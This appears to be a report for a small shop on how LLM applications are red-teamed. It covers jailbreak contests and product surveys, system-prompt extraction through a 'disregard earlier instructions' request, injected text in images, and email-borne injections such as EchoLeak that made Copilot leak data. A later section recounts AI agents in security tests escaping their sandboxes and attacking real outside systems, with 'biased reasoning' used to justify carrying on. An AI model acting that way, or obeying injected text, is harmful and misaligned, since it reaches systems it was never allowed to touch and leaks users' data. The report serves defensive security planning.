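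Prizes also influence what contestants look for. In the spring 2025 contest, Gray Swan divided $45,000 equally among successful attacks, but paid nobody for a second way of breaking the same model on the same task. Contestants therefore had more reason to collect easy wins than to find out how many weaknesses one model had. In the later contest, Gray Swan hid the models' names and varied which one each person saw first. Between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, so uneven attention probably doesn't explain the large differences between them.

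The percentages also depend on what contestants knew. In the later contest, they could see the conversation so far and the exact action they had to trigger, which a stranger attacking the shop would have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not test attacks over several turns.

None of these figures measures the share of ordinary customers' chats that will go wrong. If one message in 10,000 to the shop's bot is an attack and one attack in 200 works, then one message in two million leads to a failure. But the shop can't learn from a contest how common attacks on its bot are. Indirect injection makes the failure rate even harder to estimate, because one malicious review of a popular kettle could enter thousands of customers' chats.

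A contest that nobody wins doesn't prove a system is safe, especially if the rules ban automation. Gray Swan's own automated attacker made up to 200 attempts per scenario on Beam. Individual attempts rarely worked, but the attacker found a successful attack in most scenarios outside biology and chemistry.

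## What tests of deployed products have found

People who test a product already on sale can rarely see its system prompt or filters and may not know which model it uses. Contest organisers, by contrast, usually build their own targets and fill them with invented records. When testers of released products type attacks into chatbots, they get forbidden content fairly often and system prompts much less often. Some of the most serious published data leaks came instead through emails that an assistant read on a user's behalf.

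### Seventeen web products

Unit 42's *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* reports results as of 10 November 2024, so the models it covers are now two years old. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, started from a list of the top 50 generative AI web products compiled by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and tested 17 that offered chat or text generation. The testers used each product's default model through its ordinary web page. This made automation difficult, so they entered the attacks and judged the replies by hand.

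The testers had eight goals. Five were to elicit content involving self-harm, malware, hate, weapons that threaten the public, or criminal activity. The other three were to extract the system prompt, the model's training data, or personal data. For each goal, they tried eight known kinds of attack, six using a single message and two using a longer conversation. They wrote five prompts for each kind and sent each prompt five times. Across 17 products, that makes 2,550 single-message attempts and 850 conversations per goal.

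| Goal | Success with single messages | Success with longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 28.3% | 54.6% |
| Criminal activity | 20.7% | 39.5% |
| System prompt | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Training data | 0.4% | 0% |
| Personal data | 0% | 0% |

The other three content goals fell between the first two rows, and every product gave way to at least some jailbreaks.

Longer conversations look far more effective for content partly because the single-message column averages good methods with bad ones. An attacker could also choose to wrap the request in a story in a single message, which worked between 52.1 and 73.9 per cent of the time, depending on the goal. DAN, an old single-message trick that asks the model to play a character without restrictions, had dropped below 10 per cent. The two conversation methods averaged 45.9 and 43.2 per cent on the content goals. Unit 42 had picked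 them because they seemed the most effective, and it warned that this could bias the comparison.

The figure for system prompts is the same kind of average. Only one of the six single-message methods, a plain instruction to disregard earlier instructions, extracted any prompts. It worked in 9.9 per cent of its 425 attempts, or about 42 times. The other five methods never worked, so the average across all six is 1.6 per cent. Those 42 or so leaks could have come from two products that leaked almost every time or from many that leaked occasionally, and the shop would want to know which.

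The results for training data show how much this can matter. All of the roughly ten successes came from one method, and Unit 42 found only one product still vulnerable to it. If all ten came from that product, the attack worked there in about 10 of 25 attempts, so the table's rate of 0.4 per cent would be about 40 per cent for that product.

Unit 42 had expected the products to add strong protections to those of the underlying models. It did not test the models by themselves, so its results can't show how much protection the products added. It also doesn't explain how its testers distinguished real system prompts from invented ones. Palo Alto Networks sells tools for controlling employees' use of AI, so it has some interest in alarming results, though the low figures for leaks do little to serve that interest.

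### Later surveys of system prompts

A year later, *When AI Meets the Web* (2025) reported a much higher figure. The researchers picked 300 random websites whose chatbots used the same third-party plugin, a ready-made component that a site owner adds instead of building a bot. Simply asking for the system prompt worked in 1 per cent of cases. The researchers extracted prompts from 219 of the chatbots, or 73 per cent, when they used a direct injection flaw they had already identified.

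The two results are compatible because the 73 per cent is a share of websites, the 1.6 per cent is a share of attempts, and the second team knew of a specific flaw before it started. The 73 per cent figure does not describe chatbots in general, since all 300 sites had the same supplier. But a small business is quite likely to buy a plugin of this kind. If the kitchen shop did, it and hundreds of other sites could inherit a flaw that the shop's own developers had no part in.

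The researchers wanted the prompts partly to learn what developers write. They built three typical prompts from the most common patterns for use in controlled experiments, one insecure and two with added protective instructions. Earlier collections contained realistic prompts, but none came from working web chatbots.

*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) covers a wider range of suppliers. Its sample has 1,200 applications, 200 from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, and platforms run by ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The researchers balanced each group by popularity, function and category, so the sample represents ordinary applications better than a list of the most popular products would. The results identify the platforms only by letter, so companies can't use them to compare platforms when choosing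 where to build a bot.

### Microsoft's hundred products

Companies testing their own products can see things that outsiders can't. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that Microsoft's AI red team, founded in 2018, had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 generative AI products by October 2024. Some of these products were models on their own, and others were assistants, plugins and features that connect a model to other software. The team worked mostly on application security in 2021 and has since spent a growing share of its time on harmful content.

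It describes each case under five headings: the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness and the impact. For the kitchen shop, the system might be the support bot and the actor a greedy customer. The method would be direct prompt injection, the weakness a refund limit that exists only in the system prompt, and the impact a £25 refund. Separating the weakness from the impact is useful because the same jailbreak can matter a great deal in one product and hardly at all in another. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a single model that could help with creative writing or summarise patients' records. They recommend starting with the harmful outcome and working backwards to the ways of causing it.

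Testers do not always have to play attackers. In one operation they played users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one, to see how a chatbot responded. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the same harmful reply is probably worse when it goes to an innocent user than to a jailbreaker, though most AI safety research assumes an attacker.

Much of that research also uses attacks that take a lot of computation, because they calculate the best input from the model's internal workings. Most commercial products don't give outsiders the access these attacks need. Microsoft's testers found that attacks written manually often worked as well, and sometimes better. In one case, a model that accepts images usually refused a forbidden request in typed text but often complied when the same request appeared as text in an image.

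More capable models can be vulnerable to more kinds of attack. Larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 family followed users' instructions better, which may also have made them easier to jailbreak. Smaller models sometimes can't understand encoded messages, in which case there is no point testing them with encoded attacks.

Some of the flaws had nothing to do with language models. One application processed video with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media program. An attacker could upload a specially made file to get the server to reach internal systems. The product team updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite outside researchers who reconstructed encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by observing the lengths of the tokens. That attack exploited how the replies were transmitted rather than the model, so only safer transmission could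 stop it.

A single attack can exploit both kinds of weakness. In another operation, the testers used handwritten prompt injections to learn about an application's internal functions and then to produce code that extracted private user data when it ran. Testing only the model, or running a conventional test that ignored it, would have missed this attack.

Bullwinkel and colleagues were authorized to attack the products and had access to the people who built them, so their account is good evidence that these failures occur. It gives no figures for how many products had each flaw, or for how often simple methods beat complicated ones. Microsoft also selected the five case studies from more than 80 operations. The testers often couldn't say how common a failure was. When they got a harmful reply, they might not know how likely the prompt was to produce another one, why it had worked, or whether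 everyone would agree that the reply was harmful. To check an image generator for gender bias, they sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

### Cases from a consultancy

Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes cases from the consultancy's work for paying clients. The article advertises Kroll's AI security testing, so the cases show what can go wrong but not how often. Kroll says it completed more than 100 assessments involving generative AI in 2025 and "frequently" found prompt injection, but it does not give a count of those findings or name the clients.

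One of Kroll's clients was a retailer whose application read photographs of receipts, looked for a record of the purchase and issued refunds automatically. Doubtful cases were supposed to go to a person. Kroll's testers added text to the picture of an invoice and got the application to approve a refund immediately. Microsoft's testers had found the same weakness to text in images. If the kitchen shop lets customers send a photo of the dented kettle, its test plan should include photos, because a tester who only types would miss this weakness.

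Testers got past a filter meant to catch injection attempts on an online pharmacy's chatbot and made the bot give inaccurate information about drugs. A health insurance application went beyond the guidance it was meant to offer. It could also be made to put malicious code into a personalised brochure, which put users' health data at risk. The brochure flaw was the more serious of the insurance application's two problems, and a review of the chat alone could have missed it.

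### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send a company's confidential data to an outsider. They named the flaw EchoLeak. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case from Aim Security's account and other public sources.

Copilot can read an employee's email and any files the employee can open. An attacker who couldn't log in to Copilot could still send the employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, it might retrieve that email along with internal documents and follow the instructions. Its answer then caused the employee's software to send confidential text to the attacker's server, without anyone clicking anything.

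The researchers got past three Microsoft safeguards: a classifier that looked for injection attempts, a filter that removed outside links from replies, and a browser rule that blocked content from unapproved sites. The browser rule failed because one of the approved addresses belonged to a Microsoft service that could contact other sites. This is a conventional web flaw and doesn't involve a language model.

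Aim Security reported the problem to Microsoft privately in January. Microsoft partly fixed it in the spring and completed the fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

Microsoft scored the vulnerability's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from the Spanish cybersecurity institute, lists the same score. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both assessors agreed that an attacker needed no account and no action from the victim. Their scores differed this much on the same facts, which is a reason not to rank products by severity score.

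Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers. Three days after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA also assessed exploitation as "none", according to the catalogue record reproduced by GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database.

Only researchers are known to have used EchoLeak, so Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling it the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a working AI product. Copilot had also had a similar flaw before. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how an emailed injection could collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link. Unlike EchoLeak, that attack worked only if the victim clicked. Researchers found the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July.

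To prevent such attacks, Reddy and Gujral propose separating outside content from internal documents before either reaches the model. Copilot might then overlook an outside email that the employee needs. The kitchen shop would face the same trade-off if it let its bot summarise suppliers' emails and search customers' orders in the same session. It could avoid most of the risk by using a separate bot, with no access to orders, to summarise the emails.

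Researchers have found the same combination of untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out in other products. ShadowLeak, reported in June 2025, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. OpenAI fixed it in early August. The data was sent from OpenAI's servers rather than from the user's computer, so an employer's own monitoring might have recorded nothing, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) confirmed another path for leaking data in a deployed chatbot, where the attacker controlled only outside content that the chatbot read.

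### ReLeak, eighteen months later

On 3 December 2026, the EchoLeak team published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The team now works for Cato Networks, which bought Aim Security in September 2025. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced the findings for Cato, and *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) gives the dates and catalogue numbers.

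All three began like EchoLeak, with an email that the victim did not have to open and a later question to Copilot. One sent the data out through images in Copilot's replies, another through documents that Copilot created, and the third through Copilot's tool for running code, which was supposed to have no network access. Microsoft rated the third flaw critical, with a score of 8.6.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the one in the code tool on 17 September, four to seven weeks after the report, and the other two in mid-November, after roughly 12 to 16 weeks. Cato knows of no customer who was affected. Two of the three catalogue entries were still empty when the news came out, so public information about those flaws came mainly from Cato.

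Microsoft's earlier repair had blocked the routes EchoLeak used to send data out, but Copilot still couldn't reliably tell an instruction in a stranger's email from one given by its user. Each new ability then created another way for data to leak. Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells AI security products and benefits if customers believe this, but Microsoft did patch all three flaws, and its protections against injected instructions had blocked none of the attacks.

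In the 2025 report on Microsoft's hundred products, Bullwinkel and colleagues predicted that layers of protection would make prompt injection much less of a problem without eliminating it, as they have done with the buffer overflow, an old type of memory error. Copilot has not reached that point yet. Besides ReLeak, SearchLeak came to light in June 2026 and CoSnitch in August. SearchLeak could have allowed data theft with one click, according to Underhill (2026) in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. CoSnitch used malicious web addresses and planted false material in the assistant's memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Microsoft fixed CoSnitch on its own servers too.

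Many researchers test Copilot because it is widely used and has access to valuable data, and because Microsoft pays for vulnerability reports. These disclosures therefore don't show that it is less secure than its competitors. A less popular assistant could have the same flaws without anyone having published them.

### Failures that stay private

Researchers usually publish only when they have broken something, so published cases can't supply a failure rate. Calculating one requires the number of products and attempts that produced nothing. Unit 42 gives these numbers, but Microsoft's and Kroll's reports do not. The 17 products in the first study were among the most popular on the web, though, and their results may not carry over to a small shop's support bot.

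Companies can also find and repair a flaw in a hosted service without telling anyone. Customers benefit from the quick repair, but they may never learn that their data was exposed in the meantime. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, accept that companies may be using red-teaming effectively in private. They object to presenting it as a cure for every risk, which they think comes close to "security theater", and they offer a list of questions to guide future tests. Outsiders who know only that a company red-teamed its product can't tell how thorough the test was.

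Statements that nobody exploited a flaw need similar care. Microsoft can search its own records for signs of an attack, but its customers mostly have to trust what it reports. In a case like ShadowLeak, where the data leaves from the provider's servers, a victim might have no evidence to find.

### When a leaked prompt matters

The best-known leaks of system prompts did little visible damage. In 2023, people extracted the prompt of Microsoft's Bing Chat, revealing its codename, Sydney, and its rules of behaviour. The same year, someone extracted the prompt of Snapchat's My AI, which contained its personality and content rules. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) cites both leaks as proof of real-world consequences, but the exposed material it lists includes no passwords or customer records. The leaks were embarrassing, and knowing the rules may have helped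 people look for ways round them. The limited damage is consistent with bounty programmes' usual practice of paying nothing for a prompt alone.

A prompt can be valuable even if it contains no secret. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* reports that many applications on the GPT Store and Poe consist largely of a hidden prompt. Anyone who extracts that prompt has most of what they need to copy the product. The other four platforms in the survey let developers add tools and workflows, which a copier would presumably have to rebuild.

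The danger is greater if the prompt holds a password or access key. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* says that prompts do "in many cases", but it gives no figure, so how common this is remains unclear. It supports its general warning with client work by Swept AI, a company that offers red-teaming. Most of the models that Serpa and colleagues tested revealed a planted code, so a developer who puts a key in a prompt shouldn't rely on the model to keep it private.

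An attacker may not need to read the system prompt to misuse a tool it guards. Kroll assessed a telephone support line where an AI agent checked callers' identity by asking about their past transactions and could then reset their passwords. Leaking the questions would matter little, since every caller hears them. But the agent also had access to the answers, so a successful injection could disclose a customer's transactions and help an attacker get into the account. Kroll describes this as a possibility and does not say that its testers took over an account. In the refund case, the testers did get a payment approved, and nothing in Kroll's description suggests that they had seen the system prompt. EchoLeak didn't depend on a leaked prompt either.

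If a tester gives the kitchen shop a copy of its bot's system prompt, the shop should cancel and replace any key in it the same day. It should also move into code any refund limit or access rule that exists only in the prompt. The instructions about tone don't need to change.

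## When a test goes outside its rules

In 2026, several security tests reached systems that the testers had no permission, or only disputed permission, to enter. These were intrusions into ordinary computer systems, not attempts to get past a system prompt. They still matter for LLM applications because AI agents did much or all of the work, and a firm that the kitchen shop hires may well use agents too. The cases are relevant to the parts of any rules of engagement that cover scope, stopping and reporting.

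### Cathedral and Anthropic

Cathedral, a months-old security startup founded by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, ran AI agents against Anthropic under Anthropic's bug bounty. The *Washington Post* reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report, and *Former DOGE Staffers’ New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises the findings. The agents took less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. They got in through flaws in third-party business software that Anthropic uses.

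Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems. Those systems held business contact details for customers and partners, and some basic user account records. Anthropic said Cathedral did not reach source code, model weights or users' conversations with Claude. It also said the researchers had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, so the 12 hours probably cover only the route that worked.

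*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the company's monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day. That leaves open how much the monitoring missed. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of the *Post*'s reporting. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the draft at the *Post*'s invitation. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but he said such risks are hard for any company to control.

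Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing all its activity, and of overstating what the findings meant for national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with best practice (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). This doesn't answer the charge about disclosure, because a tester can access very little data and still not disclose everything it did.

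Anthropic's bounty rules, published in May 2026, bar researchers from exploiting a flaw "beyond what is minimally required" to prove that it exists. Researchers must also avoid opening any data or messages the flaw exposes, except inadvertently, and they may not keep copies. Deliberately opening exposed data therefore breaks the rules, even if the researcher opens very little. Cathedral's draft described some of the Slack messages as discussing Anthropic's advanced models, which suggests that a person or an agent read at least part of them. Whether that was inadvertent depends on what the agents were told to look for, which neither side's reported statements cover.

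A tester's promise not to keep certain data is harder to honor when the test involves an agent. A human tester who finds a folder called "salaries" can note the name and stop, but an agent often reads a file to find out what it contains, which may leave a copy of the data in its log.

Anthropic's charge, as reported, does not specify which activity was missing, so it is also hard to check against the rules. The rules require researchers to report accidental access to data and to give steps for reproducing a flaw, but they don't require researchers to report everything they tried. Leaving out data it had seen would be a clear breach, but if Cathedral left out only its failed attempts, it is hard to identify a clause it broke.

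The suppliers' permission is a separate problem. Anthropic's disclosure policy of February 2025 excludes systems that a third party owns, operates or controls, even if they have an Anthropic web address. The newer bounty rules refer only to "Anthropic's systems", but they offer a discretionary $100 for flaws that third parties fix with Anthropic's help, so Anthropic expected some reports of flaws in third-party systems. Cathedral says it notified the suppliers, but telling them after a break-in is not the same as getting their consent.

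### Claude in tests that were not sealed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, it added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, after finding a set of runs that its first search had missed.

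All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the exercises. Anthropic ran the models without their usual cyber safeguards, which is standard when measuring what a model can do. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

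| Model | What it reached | How the model behaved |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Third parties' systems | It broke in after it had been unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the fictional target, including a database of several hundred rows | In all four runs it recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 outside systems that installed malicious software it had published, then a security company's database | It repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation |
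| Internal research model | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | It stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

Anthropic did not identify three of the incidents until 24 July, although the earliest dated from April. The fourth, from January, came to light in August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected anything. The quickest response came from the public repository where Mythos 5 published its software, whose security systems removed it after about an hour. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

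Anthropic first identified six of these runs among the 141,006 it searched, or about one in 23,500. This is not a usable failure rate, because the total covers runs in which Claude *could* have had internet access, and Anthropic doesn't give the number in which it did. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no further case of similar severity, but most of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking.

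### Would a written scope have stopped them?

None of the instructions stated which systems were in scope or limited where Claude could look. In July, Anthropic thought a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. It also judged the incidents closer to operational failures than model failures, because the models appeared to believe that everything they encountered was part of the exercise.

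By September, Anthropic had withdrawn part of this explanation. It regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. In a new assessment, it found that the models had pursued the task recklessly and shown "biased reasoning", meaning that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

To test this, Anthropic reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when there were added clues that the attack was unauthorised, so a written scope might have helped with that model. But making it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Even the internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

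Anthropic also built simulated exercises, including one whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. In its imitation of the misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so these rates may not apply to real systems. But a testing firm could hardly accept a rate near 30 per cent from an agent working on a client's network.

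Anthropic still thinks that isolating the exercises from the internet, as intended, would have prevented the incidents. McKerchar makes a similar point for the security company Sophos in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, calling OpenAI's case more a story of containment than of an attacker. The models' behaviour affected how much harm followed, but containment is what a customer can check. The kitchen shop cannot retrain the model behind a firm's agent, but it can ask the firm to show that the agent cannot reach the live website.

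Other organisations reported similar incidents. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" during a test, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) attributes the model's internet access to a mistake by Meta's evaluation partner. Google confirmed a case in September in which Gemini entered three companies' systems, according to the *Indian Express*.

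Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. When a test needs a connection, testers can't seal the environment, so they have to control which addresses the agent can reach.

### Human testers with an LLM beside them

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a person directing the agent keeps it within scope, using a survey and a controlled experiment.

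The survey had 167 respondents with penetration testing experience, 159 of whom had used LLM tools for it in the past year. The researchers recruited through security communities and by word of mouth, so the sample may favour enthusiasts. Sixty respondents usually gave the LLM a whole goal and let it plan and carry out the steps under supervision. Of these, 26 named straying beyond the scope or safety limits as one of their two most frequent problems, compared with only one of the 18 who used an LLM for local assistance. One respondent explained that the limits may get lost as a session gets longer and the tool compresses its earlier text.

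Yu and colleagues matched 40 people into 20 pairs, mainly by experience. Each person had eight hours to attack an identical practice network with the same authorised scope. One person in each pair could use Claude Code running on the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the other could not use any LLM. The researchers also ran the same agent alone.

| | With an LLM | Without an LLM | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
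| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Testers who got a finding inside the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Testers who went out of scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |
| Out-of-scope actions in total | 505 | 8 | 73 |

The LLM made people more productive, although the highest individual score belonged to someone working without one. The extra productivity doesn't explain the overreach, because people with an LLM produced less than three times as many findings as people without one but took 63 times as many out-of-scope actions.

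Four people were responsible for 87 per cent of those 505 actions. When these four and their partners are left out, 11 of 16 testers with an LLM still went out of scope, compared with 2 of 16 without one. The total is therefore a poor guide to what a typical tester does, but the difference in how many people went out of scope is reliable for this set-up.

Yu and colleagues counted each operation against an unauthorised machine, and each scan of an unauthorised part of the network, as one action, whether or not it caused harm. They used only one model, which they chose partly because it seldom interrupted authorised testing with safety objections. A more cautious model might overreach less but also find less. People may also have been more careless on a practice network than they would be on a client's.

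All 20 people with an LLM had told it the authorised scope at the start. They also intervened 1,131 times, and 243 of those interventions restricted or stopped what the agent was doing. People made about 200 of the 243 on their own initiative and only about 40 in response to the agent, so a tester who waits for the agent to ask before setting limits may set them too late. After 54 per cent of the restrictions, the agent stayed on its current line of attack or resumed it. The agent may still have been complying, since a restriction can narrow a line of attack without closing it, but this is a reason to have a way of stopping the agent that doesn't depend on it following instructions.

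### Putting controls behind the scope

For the kitchen shop, the simplest control is to limit the testing agent's network access to named addresses, such as the copy of the bot and the payment company's test mode. Someone should try to reach a forbidden address from the agent's machine before the test starts. The agent should also have only the dummy accounts' passwords, so that it can't log in to a real customer's account by mistake.

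A list of permitted targets doesn't cover everything an agent might affect. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that Mythos 5 never contacted the 15 systems that ran its software and had no information about them. Those systems fetched the software themselves during normal operation. The shop's rules of engagement already keep test reviews away from the live bot, and the network should enforce this by blocking the agent from publishing to the live site.

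The firm should log both the agent's actions and its stated reasons, in a form the agent cannot alter. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

A log can also prevent disputes over whether the testers disclosed everything, if the contract entitles the shop to the full record. Anthropic's bounty rules require researchers to label their requests with their HackerOne name, and the shop could ask for a similar label so that it can tell the test from a real attack when monitoring its system.

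Someone also has to be able to cut the agent's connection immediately. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, which is too long for one person to watch. When the agent first tries to reach a blocked address, the system could pause it automatically and call the person on duty, who decides whether it may continue. The agent also needs a permitted way to give up, since the early Opus 4.6 went on to attack outsiders after failing to abort its task.

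The contact list should include the shop's suppliers. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday and began notifying the affected organisations the following Monday, but by that Thursday there was still one it hadn't reached. If the shop's testers end up in the courier's tracking system at midnight, they will need a phone number that someone will answer at that hour.
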